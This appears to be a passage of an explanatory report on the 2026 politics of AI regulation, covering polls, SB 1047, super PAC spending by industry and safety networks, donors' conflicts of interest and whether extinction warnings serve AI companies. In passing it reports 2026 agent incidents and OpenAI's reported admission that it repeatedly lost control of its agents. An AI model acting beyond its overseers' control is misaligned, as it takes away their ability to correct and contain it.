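In a 2025 report, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A group's general hopefulness about AI therefore seems to be a poor predictor of its view of regulation. But these group averages don't show whether the most worried experts were also the keenest on new laws. An expert could also expect AI to do a lot of good and still fear a small chance of disaster.

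Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62% to 25%, with strong support in both parties, in a poll whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on. The poll can't show how many of those in favour were thinking about catastrophe.

If other commitments drive much of the opposition to AI laws, they probably drive much of the support as well. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mostly because of the environment and their quality of life. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott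 and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people named other issues, such as the cost of living.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed minds

Andrew Ng held to his position after the agent incidents of 2026, although they gave opponents a reason to reconsider. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he called the warnings science fiction and a public relations wave meant to shape regulation, much as he had at a Senate forum in 2023.

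His consistency doesn't show that his position is independent of his estimate of the risk. To show that, his estimate would have to rise while his position stayed the same, and his estimate apparently never rose. He could reasonably say that the incidents gave him no reason to raise it, since they did little damage and had no direct connection with extinction.

President Trump's policy changed more than his stated view of the risk did. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he had no concerns about extinction. Within three weeks he signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside auditors. His administration had already withdrawn public access to an Anthropic model over security fears. Officials who never accepted the extinction argument may have responded to the smaller, more concrete danger that models would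 help people break into computers. If so, asking opponents about extinction does not capture the risk estimate that matters most to them.

OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, but without any known change in its estimate of the risk.

Amodei passes the test most clearly, although he was never an optimist. He called for pacing only once he judged that the danger was growing quickly. Goldman reports that he said in June 2024 that the regulation in SB 1047 was too early. He now wants a stronger federal law.

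### Who paid for the election campaigns

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. The side backed by investors and OpenAI's president spent $27.9 million, while safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, or 61% of the total.

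The figures come from the news site Transformer's tracker, which collects new Federal Election Commission filings every six hours (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives a combined total of $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI committees, $170 million of it from crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI, reasonably close to Gage's figure given that the two may count different committees. The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, could still change the totals.

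| Network | Main donors | What it wants | Donors' possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One federal law in place of state laws | Stakes in OpenAI and in AI startups |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Stakes in Anthropic |
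| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Jobs and workers' rights |

The industry side spent less on federal races, but Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Gage says more than $20 million was left after the election. The tracker's total also leaves out state races and much of what nonprofits spend to influence policy. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that treats both OpenAI and Anthropic as interested parties, puts the combined gifts of the two companies and several named executives and investors at over $180 million.

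In late June, Fortune (2026) put spending at $22 million for the industry side and nearly $28 million for the safety side. The industry side therefore added only about $6 million over the next four months, while the safety and populist groups added about $16 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two largest networks had concentrated on a single Democratic primary in New York, where they spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act. Bores lost, but Wiener won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support.

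Neither side's money has been easy to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules. Anthropic stipulated that its money for the nonprofit Public First Action could not go towards elections, but Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated election committee in one quarter. The nonprofit may have met Anthropic's condition by using other donors' money, but Anthropic's gift would still have helped by covering expenses that those donors would otherwise have funded.

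According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic said it donated because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation. In the same report, White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Both explanations could be true, because a company that believes its rival is reckless has a moral and a commercial reason to support rules that would restrain that rival.

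Donations also don't match beliefs as neatly as the networks' names suggest. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that OpenAI researchers gave to the safety side while OpenAI's president, Brockman, was funding the opposing side. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a staff revolt. Some safety donors told Curi that they gave mainly because they feared industry money would silence candidates.

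### Funding and interests in the SB 1047 fight

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. Goldman reports that the Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Curi describes the foundation as having close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round, funded other groups that backed the bill.

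Hendrycks had his own stake in an AI company, which he gave up after critics called it a conflict of interest. Astral Codex Ten estimated that this cost him about $20 million.

Several opponents had at least as much at stake. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024. Fei-Fei Li had founded a startup worth over a billion dollars with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Astral Codex Ten points out that her Fortune article against the bill did not mention this. Ron Conway, an investor and a major donor to Newsom, apparently lobbied against the bill, and NOTUS (2026) lists him among Leading the Future's main donors in 2025.

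Interests can be reputational as well as financial. Someone who has spent ten years warning of disaster, or calling such warnings science fiction, would find it embarrassing to be wrong.

### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Ng and many others think AI companies promote fear for their own benefit. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

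Critics suggest that AI companies warn of extinction because a product that could end the world sounds impressive to customers, because the warnings may distract people from present harms, and because they could lead to rules that keep competitors out. OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public, so even a small effect on investors would be worth a lot of money.

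Alexander, who supports AI safety work and writes Astral Codex Ten, has three replies. He says researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried, citing the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents were mostly academics. He also says the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Finally, he thinks the supposed schemes would be incredibly dumb.

Altman's history fits the second reply. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He can't have invented that belief to sell ChatGPT. But people can sincerely hold a belief and still choose to publicise it when that helps them, so this reply explains where the warnings came from better than it explains their timing.

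The warnings have also brought the companies an antitrust suit and the president's scorn. That makes it hard to believe the warnings were purely a marketing scheme, although they could have been one that failed.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction theory in experiments published in PNAS in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different kinds of news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The results are evidence against the theory as it applies to ordinary readers, but a legislature has limited time and might still pass one bill instead of another.

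Safety advocates want some things that would help Anthropic and others that would ruin it. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among these advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Anthropic's investors could profit from keeping responsible developers in the lead, but it is hard to see how they would profit from persuading developers to stop.

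### When a motive matters

People's motives for making an argument don't determine whether it is sound. Ng's claim that the law should treat a model like an electric motor became no stronger or weaker when he joined Amazon's board, and anyone can test it by comparing models with peroxide and synthetic DNA, without trusting him. Bengio is likewise right that nobody can recall published weights, whoever funds the groups that repeat his point.

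Testimony is different, because the listener has to rely on the speaker. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and one of its developers then warns that it is. If she would give that warning 80% of the time when the model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't, her warning should raise your estimate to about 47%. If the warning also helps to sell shares, so that she would give it 40% of the time even for a harmless model, your estimate should rise only to about 18%. If she would give it whether or not the model was dangerous, your estimate should stay at 10%, because her interest in giving the warning isn't evidence that the model is safe.

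The same discount applies to Andreessen Horowitz when it predicts that startups will leave California, since the firm would profit if legislators believed it. It applies less to statements that hurt the speaker, so OpenAI's reported admission that it repeatedly lost control of its agents is fairly convincing. Hinton quit Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which removes one reason to doubt him. That doesn't make him right about the probability of catastrophe, and neither he nor LeCun has a record of such predictions that anyone could check.
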